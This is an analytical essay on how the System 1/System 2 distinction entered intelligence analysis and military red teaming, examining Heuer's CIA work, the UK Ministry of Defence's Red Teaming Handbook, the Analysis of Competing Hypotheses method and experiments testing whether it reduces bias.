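# System 1 and System 2 in red teaming and intelligence analysis

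## How the two-systems idea entered intelligence analysis

System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' names for two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, and takes little effort. People use it when they answer the phone and hear at once that the caller is angry. System 2 is slow, effortful and deliberate, and most people need it to multiply 17 by 24. Evans and Stanovich (2013) call the distinction ancient in origin. Psychologists call theories based on this distinction dual-process theories.

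Armed forces and intelligence agencies have adopted the two-systems idea to explain why analysts make mistakes. On this account, fast thinking leaves people open to cognitive bias, a systematic error in how they search for, interpret or judge information. The most familiar example is probably confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour information that supports what one already believes. The proposed remedy is the structured analytic technique ("structured method" for short), a step-by-step procedure that records an analyst's reasoning so that others can check it. Following the steps should make the analyst think slowly and so catch the bias.

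Red teaming uses the same methods. In defence and intelligence, the term means independent, structured challenge to a plan, judgement or assumption. A few officers who were not involved in making a plan might spend a week looking for ways it could fail. (Software firms use the same term for security testing, which is a separate practice.) The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* also includes the two-systems account. The methods are older than that account, though, and the man who did most to establish them at the CIA argued for them without using it.

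### Heuer at the CIA

Richards Heuer joined the CIA in 1951 and worked on the side of the agency that runs spies until 1975, when he moved to the side that writes assessments. In his introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), CIA veteran Jack Davis credits two experiences with reviving Heuer's student interest in how anyone can know what is true. One was the case of Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB defector whose good faith the agency argued over for years. The other was a master's degree in international relations, which introduced Heuer to newer methods in social science.

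In the late 1970s an Israeli officer, Zvi Lanir, led Heuer to the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had published an article in *Science* in 1974 on the rules of thumb people use to make judgements under uncertainty and the predictable errors that result. Between 1978 and 1986 Heuer turned this research into papers for CIA analysts, writing many of them after he retired in 1979. Four also ran in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, and the CIA published the collection as a book in 1999. In the preface, Heuer says he picked the experiments that seemed most relevant and put the technical reports into language analysts could follow. He expected psychologists to complain that he had oversimplified.

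According to Davis, the CIA officials who set up new training courses in the 1980s based their lesson plans partly on the findings in Heuer's papers, and those courses influenced scores of analysts, many of whom had become managers by 1999.

### What Heuer argued

Heuer starts from mental models, or mind-sets, which are the beliefs and expectations through which an analyst reads new information. Everyone needs them because there is too much information to take in raw, but they form quickly and change slowly. In one experiment he describes, researchers flashed playing cards on a screen, some altered so that the spades were red and the hearts black. People recognised the normal cards faster and more accurately. Once they knew about the altered cards, they did better on them, but never as well as on the normal ones. Heuer comments that "trying to be objective does not ensure accurate perception."

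A second experiment is closer to an analyst's work. Researchers showed people blurred photographs of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant, and slowly brought them into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, the clearer it had to become before the viewer could name it. Heuer thinks the viewers formed an early guess and fitted each new detail to it. Analysts typically start on a problem when the evidence is vaguest. If the result carries over to their work, they may be worse placed to judge the problem than a minister who first looks at it a month later.

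Heuer treats cognitive biases similarly. He distinguishes them from cultural bias, organisational bias and self-interest, defining them as predictable mental errors caused by simplified ways of processing information. For instance, people judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object, which usually works but fails in haze. He compares biases to optical illusions because the error stays compelling even to someone who fully understands it, so a lecture on bias will not do much good by itself. Heuer was fairly careful about the limits of the laboratory evidence, which describes the tendencies of groups and cannot show that a particular analyst is biased on a particular day. He still thought it applied to the CIA, since most participants in the experiments he used were experts working in their own fields, and he had repeated some of the simpler experiments with military officers.

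Heuer gives two reasons why a written procedure might help analysts when knowing about a bias does not remove it. First, people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, so they consider the arguments for a view and then the arguments against it, but never see the two together. Writing the problem down gets around that limit. Second, analysts cannot shed their assumptions, but writing them down lets colleagues challenge them. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), his best-known attempt to address both problems, has the analyst test several explanations against the same evidence and try to refute them.

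Speed plays only a small part in this argument. Heuer does complain that officials want an explanation within two or three days of an event, and he suggests that analysts suspend judgement for as long as they can. But several of the errors he describes persist however much time people have. He reports an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence by proposing as many sequences of their own as they liked. Most had a rule in mind, such as ascending even numbers, and kept proposing sequences that fitted it. The real rule was any three ascending numbers, and only six of 29 people were right the first time they thought they had found it. When another researcher repeated the test, none of 51 were. They failed because they used a bad strategy, even though nobody was hurrying them.

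His horse-racing example also suggests that more careful study is not enough. Eight experienced handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races four times, using 5, then 10, 20 and 40 items of information about each horse. They had picked these items as the most useful. Their average accuracy stayed the same, with three getting worse and two getting better, but their confidence rose at every step. This is not a direct test of deliberation, because the experimenter varied the amount of information and not the amount of thought.

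Heuer does not use the terms "System 1", "System 2" or "dual process" in the book's first six chapters, which set out his psychology of perception, memory and judgement, or in the chapter that defines cognitive bias. His closest term is "intuitive analysis", which he contrasts with scientific method. The intuitive analyst looks for evidence that confirms a hypothesis, while the scientist looks for evidence that would refute it. This contrast concerns how people use evidence, and either approach can be quick or slow. Heuer also writes of subconscious processes that cause bias and of tools that people apply consciously, so a later reader can easily interpret his text in terms of the two systems, though that framework is the reader's addition.

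### The new vocabulary

Heuer could in principle have used dual-process theory. The psychologist Jonathan Evans published a version of it in 1984, while Heuer was still writing, and recalls that it attracted little interest until he expanded it into a book five years later. The labels "System 1" and "System 2" came later, when Keith Stanovich used them in 1999, the year the CIA published Heuer's collection. A writer in *Small Wars Journal* dates their spread among psychologists to the early 2000s and their arrival in popular culture to 2011, when Kahneman published *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

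Intelligence officers began using the terms System 1 and System 2 almost as soon as Kahneman's book appeared. In June 2012, Frank Babetski reviewed the book for *Studies in Intelligence*, which had published some of Heuer's papers, and used its terms to describe much of the CIA's work. One of his examples was Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow and drove a Jaguar on a government salary. According to Babetski, colleagues accepted a story about Ames's wife's inheritance because it was easy to accept, and his Soviet handlers preferred that no one apply System 2 thinking to it.

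In discussing forecasting, Babetski distinguishes two kinds of intuition. One comes from long practice, as when a chess master sees a strong move. The other comes from bias, feels much the same and "very often leads to trouble". He thinks structured methods spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons partly as an effort to get rid of the second kind. He calls these methods "applied System 2 thinking" in an aside, while worrying that they could drive out real expertise, but does not argue for the label.

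That phrase is hard to reconcile with two other points in Babetski's review: that System 2 is very poor at recognising a person's own biased thinking, and that Kahneman's book supplies no reliable way to reduce bias. In a footnote, Babetski tells analysts that they may already know some of these theories from Heuer, who drew on earlier work by Kahneman and Tversky. This is true of the research on biases, which dates from the 1970s, but not of the two systems, and a reader could easily miss the difference.

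Heuer himself then adopted the new terms, at least on a contents page. He and Randolph Pherson, another former CIA officer, had written the standard manual of structured methods, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, first published in 2010. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, a set of extracts that matches this first edition, includes their classification of analytic work into expert judgement, structured analysis, quantitative methods that use experts' estimates, and quantitative methods that use measured data. None of the four is labelled System 1 or System 2. Structured analysis differs from expert judgement in that other people can see the reasoning. Expert judgement, done well, already includes critical thinking, but the reasoning usually stays in one person's head until that person drafts a report. An expert who reasons carefully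 for a month and shows nobody the working would fall under expert judgement, although psychologists would call that reasoning System 2.

In the manual's second edition, Heuer and Pherson (2014) added a section called "Two Types of Thinking" and named the second chapter "Building a System 2 Taxonomy", with a "Taxonomy of System 2 Methods" inside it. Judging by these headings, they classed analytic methods as System 2 rather than dividing them between the two systems. The third edition (2020) kept the section on two types of thinking but dropped the System 2 label from its chapter and section headings. The next section is about developing a taxonomy of structured analytic techniques, and a new section matches techniques to particular cognitive limitations. The manual therefore classified methods by system in only one edition, and the methods had been used without the label before then.

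Speaking at the National Academy of Sciences in December 2009, Heuer asked his audience to remember one thing, that structured techniques are "enablers of collaboration", according to *Heuer: How To Fix Intelligence Analysis With Structured Methods* (2010), a post on the blog *Sources and Methods*. In *The Five Habits of the Master Thinker*, Pherson (2013) advised analysts in the UK Cabinet Office who lacked time for structured methods to practise five of them when time allowed, so that they could use them instinctively when it did not. By Kahneman's definitions, a skill that has become instinctive through practice belongs to System 1.

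Trainers still use the two-systems vocabulary. In an article for the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, the director of Australia's National Intelligence Academy introduces Kahneman's two systems and then describes structured methods as "tools for slowing down and being more systematic". The director says that both kinds of thinking are subject to bias, and that slowing down gives a better chance of "mitigating (not eliminating)" it. Much of the practical advice has little to do with pace. For example, analysts brainstorm in silence so that the group does not fix on the first idea someone mentions. This keeps people from influencing one another's ideas, and would presumably work just as well if everyone wrote quickly.

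In the United States, Air University's *Cognitive Influences on Decision Making*, a reading for Air Force students, presents both systems as valuable and says they often check and balance each other. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) includes a diagram in which good decisions combine both. These accounts are more favorable to System 1 than the version in which it causes the errors and System 2 corrects them.

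### Three claims in one

The phrase "applied System 2 thinking" combines three claims that need separate evidence. Agencies adopted structured analytic techniques without waiting for that evidence. As late as 2017, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) reported that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation.

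The first claim, that structured methods produce deliberate thinking, is open to doubt. An analyst can fill in a table by gut feeling, and Pherson's advice to practise the methods until they become instinctive suggests that a skilled user may not deliberate much either.

The second is that deliberate thinking reduces bias. Wason's subjects give reason to doubt this, and so does the comparison with optical illusions, since looking at an illusion for longer doesn't make it go away. People can also use the extra time to build a better case for their first idea.

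The third claim, that less bias gives more accurate judgements, is not necessarily true. Careful analysts still go wrong when evidence is missing or has been planted by an adversary. Errors can also cancel out. An analyst might start by underestimating how often states in some position go to war, but also overreact to alarming reports. Correcting only the overreaction may make the forecast worse.

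A structured method might also improve judgement by reducing the load on memory, or by letting a colleague spot a bad assumption, without making anyone think more slowly. Heuer originally recommended such methods for those reasons. A good result for a structured method would then support the method but leave the two-systems explanation unproven.

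## What the UK handbook says and what its methods make people do

Babetski's phrase "applied System 2 thinking" goes further than anything in the British manual. The third edition of the Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) mentions the two systems in four places: a paragraph near the start, a remark about answers that come easily to mind, and two glossary entries. The ministry does not claim in any of them that its techniques switch on System 2.

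The ministry's doctrine centre produced the handbook as a practical manual and warns readers not to expect an academic treatment. In April 2026 the UK Resilience Academy, the government's training body for emergencies, published a notice titled *Red Teaming Handbook* that recommends the handbook to civilian and military readers and to all government departments.

### Where the handbook puts the blame

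The main passage on System 1 and System 2 (spelled "system one" and "system two" in the handbook) is paragraph 2.3. In it, the ministry calls a tendency to think in fast, intuitive ways "one source of error" and cites Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The ministry says that fast thinking suits everyday decisions with limited consequences, but that people can run into trouble when they use it on complex problems with more at stake.

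The paragraph before it deals with pressures from outside the person. It lists the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion, and the ministry concentrates on two of them, authority and consensus. Its example of consensus is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Some engineers and managers knew about a flaw in the rocket boosters but failed to report it adequately, partly because others were keeping quiet, and not because they had missed it by thinking too fast.

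In paragraph 2.4, the ministry says the danger is bias, whether the trouble starts outside or inside the person, and describes red teaming as "a collection of techniques used to mitigate these biases". It mostly doesn't explain how the techniques do this. It calls them critical thinking skills and defines critical thinking as the rational, unbiased analysis of evidence, so it assumes that the techniques reduce bias without showing that they do.

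The part of the handbook on quick techniques lists sixteen biases and pressures under their own headings, from confirmation bias to groupthink. It connects only one with system one: the availability heuristic, the tendency to go with the answer that comes to mind most easily. For instance, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying because they could vividly picture a hijacking. By the estimate the ministry uses, the switch caused 1,595 extra deaths.

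### Earlier British doctrine

The labels had appeared in British doctrine ten years earlier, in the Ministry of Defence's *Decision-Making and Problem Solving* (2011), a note for commanders on how people think alone, in teams and in organisations. It came out that June, some months before Kahneman's book. The note compares intuitive with analytical thinking, and its footnotes list "System 1" and "System 2" among other names for the two.

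The comparison is more favourable to intuition than the handbook is. According to the note, intuitive thinkers are more vulnerable to bias, but experts' intuition can be very accurate, and intuition has outperformed analysis on some complex or unstructured problems. Even non-experts may do better with intuition when a problem is new and undefined. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2.3, which assigns complex problems to system two.

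The Ministry of Defence replaced the note with *Understanding and Decision-making* (2016), which kept the comparison almost word for word but dropped the footnotes with the two labels. It also added a passage from Kahneman's book in support of expert intuition. The passage describes fire commanders, who usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their heads and acted if it seemed to work. In 2021 the ministry cited the same book for the dangers of thinking fast.

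Both of the older documents tell commanders to watch for staff who rely too much on analysis, which can give "a false sense of progress". The 2016 doctrine adds that completing a template does not mean a team has reached a satisfactory result. The handbook keeps very little of this advice.

The 2011 note is also more hopeful than Heuer was that knowing about biases helps people avoid them. It says that this awareness especially helps very intelligent people, and that reading the note should provide "some measure of inoculation". The supporting footnote cites a psychology paper, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, whose title suggests, if anything, that intelligence makes little difference.

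### Quick habits and slow procedures

The handbook has two sets of techniques. The ten quick ones make up the "red team mindset", a habitual way of working that people apply to everyday problems, often when short of time. In a meeting, for example, everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and the most senior people speak last. In an assumptions check, someone searches a plan for phrases such as "typically" or "experience has shown", which can conceal an assumption. That person then asks how valid each assumption is and what would happen if it were wrong.

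The slower procedures are for more complex problems. They can take several hours and work best when a separate red team, ideally of about six members, carries them out. They include ACH and the pre-mortem, in which the team assumes that a plan has failed spectacularly and works backwards to find the causes.

The Ministry of Defence's news release *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021) describes the emphasis on quick techniques as the main difference between the 2021 handbook and earlier editions, which concentrated on setting up formal red teams. Outside teams take time to assemble and need people that a stretched organisation may not have.

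The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended the opposite, that all four UK governments bring in red teams from outside government and the Civil Service to challenge their preparations for emergencies, as the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) records. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the UK government agreed that red teams are effective but did not commit to using outside ones.

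The handbook's remedy for a System 1 error is odd because, by the Ministry of Defence's own classification, it supports more System 1 thinking. The handbook recommends brainstorming to counter the availability heuristic, the only bias it connects with System 1. The ministry's 2011 note and its 2016 successor both list brainstorming among techniques that "support unconscious thinking", and the 2011 note treats "unconscious" and "System 1" as names for the same thing.

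The best reply is that a habit can be fast and still make someone stop and think. A driver who checks the mirror out of habit doesn't decide each time to look, but may then think hard about the lorry behind. An officer who has done enough assumptions checks might likewise notice the word "typically" without trying (System 1), then spend ten minutes on whether the claim still holds (System 2). The ministry comes close to this idea when it discusses structured self-critique, a list of questions about evidence, gaps and assumptions. It writes that asking these questions systematically "at least prompts" people to challenge an established view.

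This seems right, but a lot depends on what people do after they pause. Someone can ask how valid an assumption is, answer "fairly", and move on. The ministry recognises this danger in its advice on devil's advocacy, where one person argues that the plan will fail. If the team doesn't take the exercise seriously, people may end up more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested.

Someone also has to decide which set of techniques a problem calls for, and will often decide quickly. The handbook's guidance on this choice is inconsistent. Chapter 7 recommends the quick techniques for simple, urgent problems and a red team for complex ones. But in chapter 1 the ministry justifies the quick techniques partly by saying that modern problems are complex and can unfold too fast for a formal red team. The guidance therefore supports either choice for a problem that is both complex and urgent,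 which is presumably the kind that worries commanders most.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in Fantasia

The handbook sets out ACH in eleven steps and illustrates it with an invented country called Fantasia, where someone has been setting off vehicle bombs in the capital. Fantasia is at war with its neighbour, Beravia. The Jugland Liberation Front is waging an insurgency for the independence of the south, and the Fantasian Brotherhood, a right-wing movement in the military, wants to oust the government and end the war.

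A team using ACH starts by listing as many hypotheses as is practical and giving each a short title. The three in the Fantasia example are Beravian special forces, the Liberation Front and the Brotherhood. Listing several should keep people from settling on the first plausible culprit. The hypotheses should also exclude one another, so that only one can be true. These three do not quite meet that requirement, since Beravia could be supplying the Front with explosives. There is no column for any other suspect, so the method can only rank these three.

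The team then lists the significant evidence, including its own assumptions and anything that ought to be there if a hypothesis were true but is missing. Looking for what is absent is probably a guard against seeing only what one expects. The Fantasia example has six criteria:

- previous use of this method of attack
- a claim of responsibility
- consistency with the group's stated aims
- the sophistication of the method
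- tolerance for civilian casualties
- reports of operators in the area

The table has 18 cells, with the criteria as rows and the suspects as columns. The team puts a tick in a cell if the item is consistent with the hypothesis, a cross if it is inconsistent and "N/A" if it is irrelevant. A double tick or double cross can mark especially strong evidence. Two of the Fantasia cells are N/A, one in the row on civilian casualties and one in the row on operators.

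Filling in the table is the step most directly aimed at confirmation bias. Someone who already suspects the Front may hear that it tolerates civilian deaths and feel more certain. To fill in the table, that person must also check the fact against the other two suspects, and a fact that fits all three doesn't help tell them apart. If anyone says "it all depends on" while marking a cell, the team notes the underlying assumption and considers how far to trust the mark.

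The team ranks the hypotheses by the evidence against each one, so the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies comes first, however many ticks the others have. This is another check on confirmation bias, because supporting evidence is easy to collect and often fits several explanations. In Fantasia, the Liberation Front ranks as most likely, followed by the Brotherhood and then the Beravians.

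The team should then report on all the hypotheses, including the weak ones, so that readers can see what it rejected and why. It should also consider which items best separated the hypotheses, and how the conclusion would change if one of those items were wrong. That last question should curb overconfidence. The Fantasia example stops at the ranking and shows none of these steps. It also gives no reasons for the individual marks, so readers can't check them.

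The ministry names only two errors that ACH should prevent: settling for a readily available answer, and relying on evidence that fits the alternatives equally well. Any link between the other steps and particular errors is inferred from what people are told to do in those steps.

In paragraph 9.7 the Ministry of Defence says ACH can improve decisions by forcing its users "to reconsider their thinking", but the steps do not require this. A team has to name several suspects, mark every item of evidence against every suspect and rank the suspects by the evidence against them. It does not have to give a reason for any mark, so someone could pick a favourite first and then take two minutes to fill in all 18 cells to suit that choice. A colleague could still see the marks and question them, as Heuer wanted.

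### Counting crosses

A team can also fill in the table carefully and still rank the suspects wrongly, because a simple count gives every cross the same weight. Suppose either group A or group B has bombed a market, and investigators know three things. The bomb went off at night, as 40% of A's bombs and 60% of B's do. The bombers used a stolen van, as A does in 40% of its bombings and B does in 60%. The detonator was of a type that A uses 50% of the time and B uses 10% of the time.

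| Evidence | Probability if A did it | Probability if B did it | Cross against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night attack | 0.4 | 0.6 | A |
| Stolen van | 0.4 | 0.6 | A |
| Detonator | 0.5 | 0.1 | B |

In each row, the analyst gives the cross to the group that fits the evidence less well. A gets two crosses and B gets one, so B is the better fit by this count.

The three items favour A under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The calculation assumes that the items are independent, so that a group's night attacks, for instance, are no more likely than its day attacks to involve a stolen van. The chance of seeing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 if A did it and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if B did it. If the two groups were equally likely to begin with, the probability that A did it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.036), or about 69%.

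The detonator outweighs the night attack and the van together. It is five times as likely if A did it, while the other two are each only one and a half times as likely if B did. It would take about four items of that strength to balance the detonator. The handbook's optional double cross helps a little, since using one for the detonator would give B two crosses and produce a tie. Analysts would probably also identify the detonator when they consider which items did most to separate the hypotheses, but that step comes after the ranking, and the handbook contains no instruction to go back and change the order.

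The handbook has no rule for how badly an item must fit before it counts as inconsistent. A stricter analyst, who gave crosses only to very unlikely items, would have put just one in the table, against B, and got the right answer. Two careful people could therefore agree on all the evidence and probabilities and still rank the suspects in opposite orders.

Counting becomes even less reliable when items overlap. Suppose both groups steal vans whenever they attack at night and never otherwise, so that the first two rows are one fact. The table would still show two crosses against A, but Bayes' rule would use that fact only once, and the probability of A would rise to 77%. Fantasia may have the same problem, since a group's previous use of a method and the sophistication of that method are hardly separate.

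The table also leaves out the base rate, which is how likely each suspect was before anyone looked at the evidence from this attack. If A had carried out nine in ten of the city's earlier bombings, a reasonable starting probability for A would be 90%, and the three original items would raise it to 95%. If B had carried out nine in ten, the same evidence would leave A at only 20%, even though the table would have the same crosses.

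The ministry lists base rate neglect among the biases that distort people's sense of risk, but none of the eleven steps specifically covers the base rate. A team could add the base rate as a row, and the Fantasia row on previous use of the method is close to this. But that row would count for only one cross, or two at most, however one-sided the record was.

Counting crosses would rank the hypotheses in the same order as Bayes' rule if every cross carried equal weight, the items were independent and all the hypotheses started out equally likely. Intelligence teams rarely have figures as neat as the ones above, and an invented 0.4 may be no better than a cross. But even without exact figures, they could still ask which suspect was most likely before the bomb went off.

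## Experiments on whether structured methods reduce bias

In his December 2009 talk at the National Academy of Sciences, Heuer admitted that structured methods had been tested only through the experience of the people using them. He thought it would be hard to find out whether the methods make analysts more accurate. But he offered some narrower claims about ACH that researchers could test, including that it reduces confirmation bias.

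In January 2000 Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, published a comparison of ACH with less formal approaches. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) reports that he found a significant advantage for ACH. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) calls the results mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve one of Folker's two problems but not the other.

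Nearly all the later experiments are about ACH too. They reveal little about the pre-mortem, devil's advocacy or the handbook's quick techniques.

### An explosion on a battleship

Cheikes and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation MITRE, tested confirmation bias using the April 1989 powder explosion in a gun turret of the USS Iowa. Nobody has established the cause of the explosion for certain. The 24 participants worked for a large research and development company, and 12 had experience as intelligence analysts.

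The participants considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had produced a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They received 60 items of evidence by email, in four rounds of 15. The early rounds favoured the crewman and the gun captain. Later evidence counted against both, leaving friction as the best-supported explanation in the experimenters' judgment. Half the participants learned ACH from a short tutorial and filled in the table as they read. The others read the evidence and filled in the table at the end. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the three explanations.

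Participants who favoured an explanation after one round tended to rate the next round's evidence as more supportive of it, as they would if they were biased towards their current theory. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it (0 would mean no link), a difference that could easily be chance. Participants mostly gave extra weight to evidence that suited their theory, and rarely read evidence as support for a theory it actually undermined.

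ACH seemed to help people who had never worked as analysts a great deal. Their correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among people who had worked as analysts, the correlation was worse with ACH (0.30) than without it (0.18), but this difference was again within the range of chance.

The result for novices is weaker than it looks because it compares seven people with five. Each person contributed to nine correlations, and the significance test treats the two groups' ratings as 63 and 45 independent observations. ACH may well help novices, but confirming that would require repeating the experiment with many more of them.

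The experimenters also looked at whether people stuck with their first theory. The average score for friction rose from 23 to 32 points in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other group. Heuer would have hoped for this difference, but with so few people it wasn't statistically significant. Paul Lehner and the same colleagues published the experiment in a journal in 2008, and later writers usually cite that version. It has the same 24 participants, so it shouldn't count as a second result.

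### Fifty British analysts

A later experiment tested 50 working analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day ACH course before the test, and the rest took it afterwards. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts’ written working.

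The analysts had to identify which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts also had 12 facts about the man, with figures for how common each was in every tribe. For instance, he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. If the facts are independent of one another, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

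Both groups did badly. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. Estimates for individual tribes were off by an average of 21 percentage points in the control group and 26 in the ACH group. The control group did better on both measures, but chance alone would produce gaps this large about one time in seven.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) later described the ACH group as less coherent and marginally less accurate, which is slightly stronger than those figures support. Coherent judgments obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100%. The best support for the claim is that a general tendency to give numbers that were too high accounted for 73% of the ACH group's error and 50% of the control group's, a statistically significant difference.

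The effect of ACH on accuracy was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point reduction in error to an 11-point increase, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

The typical analyst in either group would have been more accurate using either of two shortcuts. Ignoring all the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of about 13 points. Copying the tribes' shares of the population would have reduced it to about 10.

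The written working helps to explain this:

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took account of which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on key assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
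| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some totals are below 25 because not every analyst wrote enough to judge.)

ACH seemed to improve some parts of how analysts worked. When they rated how useful each fact was, the ACH group's ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the control group. But ACH analysts who were good at rating the evidence made no more accurate judgments than those who were bad at it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH directs attention to one fact at a time and then gives people a poor method for combining the facts. The lack of a step for base rates probably also reduced accuracy.

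Only five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's rule of ranking hypotheses by the evidence against them, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore didn't really test ACH as Heuer designed it, but an agency that runs a half-day course will get the method as its staff actually apply it. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts were sensible to depart from the rule, since counting both sides discards less information.

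Twenty of the 25 people in the control group reorganised the evidence without being told to, and 16 of those drew a table. The experiment therefore compares ACH with whatever structure analysts invent for themselves, and cannot show how either compares with unstructured judgement.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues got much larger improvements by adjusting the analysts' answers afterward. They first changed each person's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. Someone who gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, has 20 points too many, so each number drops by 5. This correction cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought it down to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging the answers of three people gave most of the benefit.

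Part of this gain is arithmetic. When the experimenters corrected and averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. As more random answers are averaged, the result approaches 25% for each tribe, which is a fairly good answer on this task. But the analysts did know something, because averaging their answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, and averaging random numbers did not. Even so, the analysts' corrected and averaged answers were only about as good as copying out the population shares.

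### Less tidy evidence

Unlike the participants, real analysts don't get exact percentages or an informant who has taken a truth serum. Mandel and colleagues accept this but see no reason why ACH should help with messy problems if it doesn't help with a neat one. One possible reason is that messy problems may involve more facts. Heuer saw the table as an aid to memory, and 12 facts on a sheet of paper may be too few to need one. The Iowa case, with 60 items, was closer to the conditions he had in mind, but ACH had no clear effect on experienced analysts there.

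In 2016 Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on a disguised version of the intelligence about Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. The ACH group learned the version that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. Whitesmith measured confirmation bias and serial position effects, where evidence influences people more or less depending on the order in which they receive it. ACH made no statistically significant difference to how many participants showed either one. The possibility that someone was lying had the most effect on whether participants judged information to be credible.

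The experiment was too small to be conclusive. Whitesmith calculated that an experiment of this size would detect a large benefit 78% of the time, but a medium-sized one only 45% of the time. An agency might think a medium-sized benefit well worth having.

Karvetski and Mandel recruited a much larger sample online, 227 Canadian graduates. Participants judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. In each of six cases they had a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and reports from two informants, graded for reliability on a scale NATO uses. Before starting, participants gave the probability they attached to each of these terms, so the experimenters could apply Bayes' rule to each person's own figures. Since the cases had no correct answers, the experiment tested the coherence of judgments and not their accuracy.

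ACH gave no advantage on any of the measures. Across both groups, people favoured the hypothesis that was more probable under Bayes' rule 65% of the time, and they were far too cautious. Their answers, once corrected to add up to 100%, were on average 13 points away from 50–50, when their own figures implied 33. The cases came in pairs that were identical except that the two hypotheses were swapped, so a consistent person would give matching answers. Within each pair, the ACH group's answers differed by 22 points and the control group's by 18, a borderline result (p = 0.051).

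The ACH group also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thought an informant was as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's report shouldn't have favoured either hypothesis. But in the ACH tables, such reports had about a third of the effect of evidence the participant considered conclusive.

An experiment of this size would very probably have detected a medium-sized benefit. But the participants were members of the public who saw one slide about ACH and then followed on-screen instructions, so brief training is a more serious objection here than in the British experiment. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH might harm the best analysts most, by drawing their attention away from the problem, while helping the weakest. That would fit the Iowa results for novices, but nobody has tested it properly.

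*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports an experiment comparing ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. People playing analysts estimated probabilities before and after using ACH. Their estimates were less coherent afterwards, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's. They also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence, especially when the experimenters made the overlap easier to see.

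People worked alone in all these experiments, but Heuer valued structured methods largely because they help people work together. There is very little evidence on groups. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every group and was stronger when the members started with similar beliefs. No group worked without ACH, so the experiment can't show whether the method increased or reduced the bias.

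Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers seven articles on six experiments. They conclude that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although some parts might be useful, and they advise agencies not to make it compulsory. Their reading of the results seems reasonable, but it isn't fully independent because Mandel also co-wrote the papers on the British analysts, the graffiti cases and the comparison with Bayes' rule, so more trials by other researchers would help.

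### Whether analysts have the bias

ACH can only reduce confirmation bias in people who have it, and most people in both groups of the British experiment weighed evidence for and against. Four of the 20 control analysts whose method was clear relied only on supporting evidence, as did one of the 25 in the ACH group.

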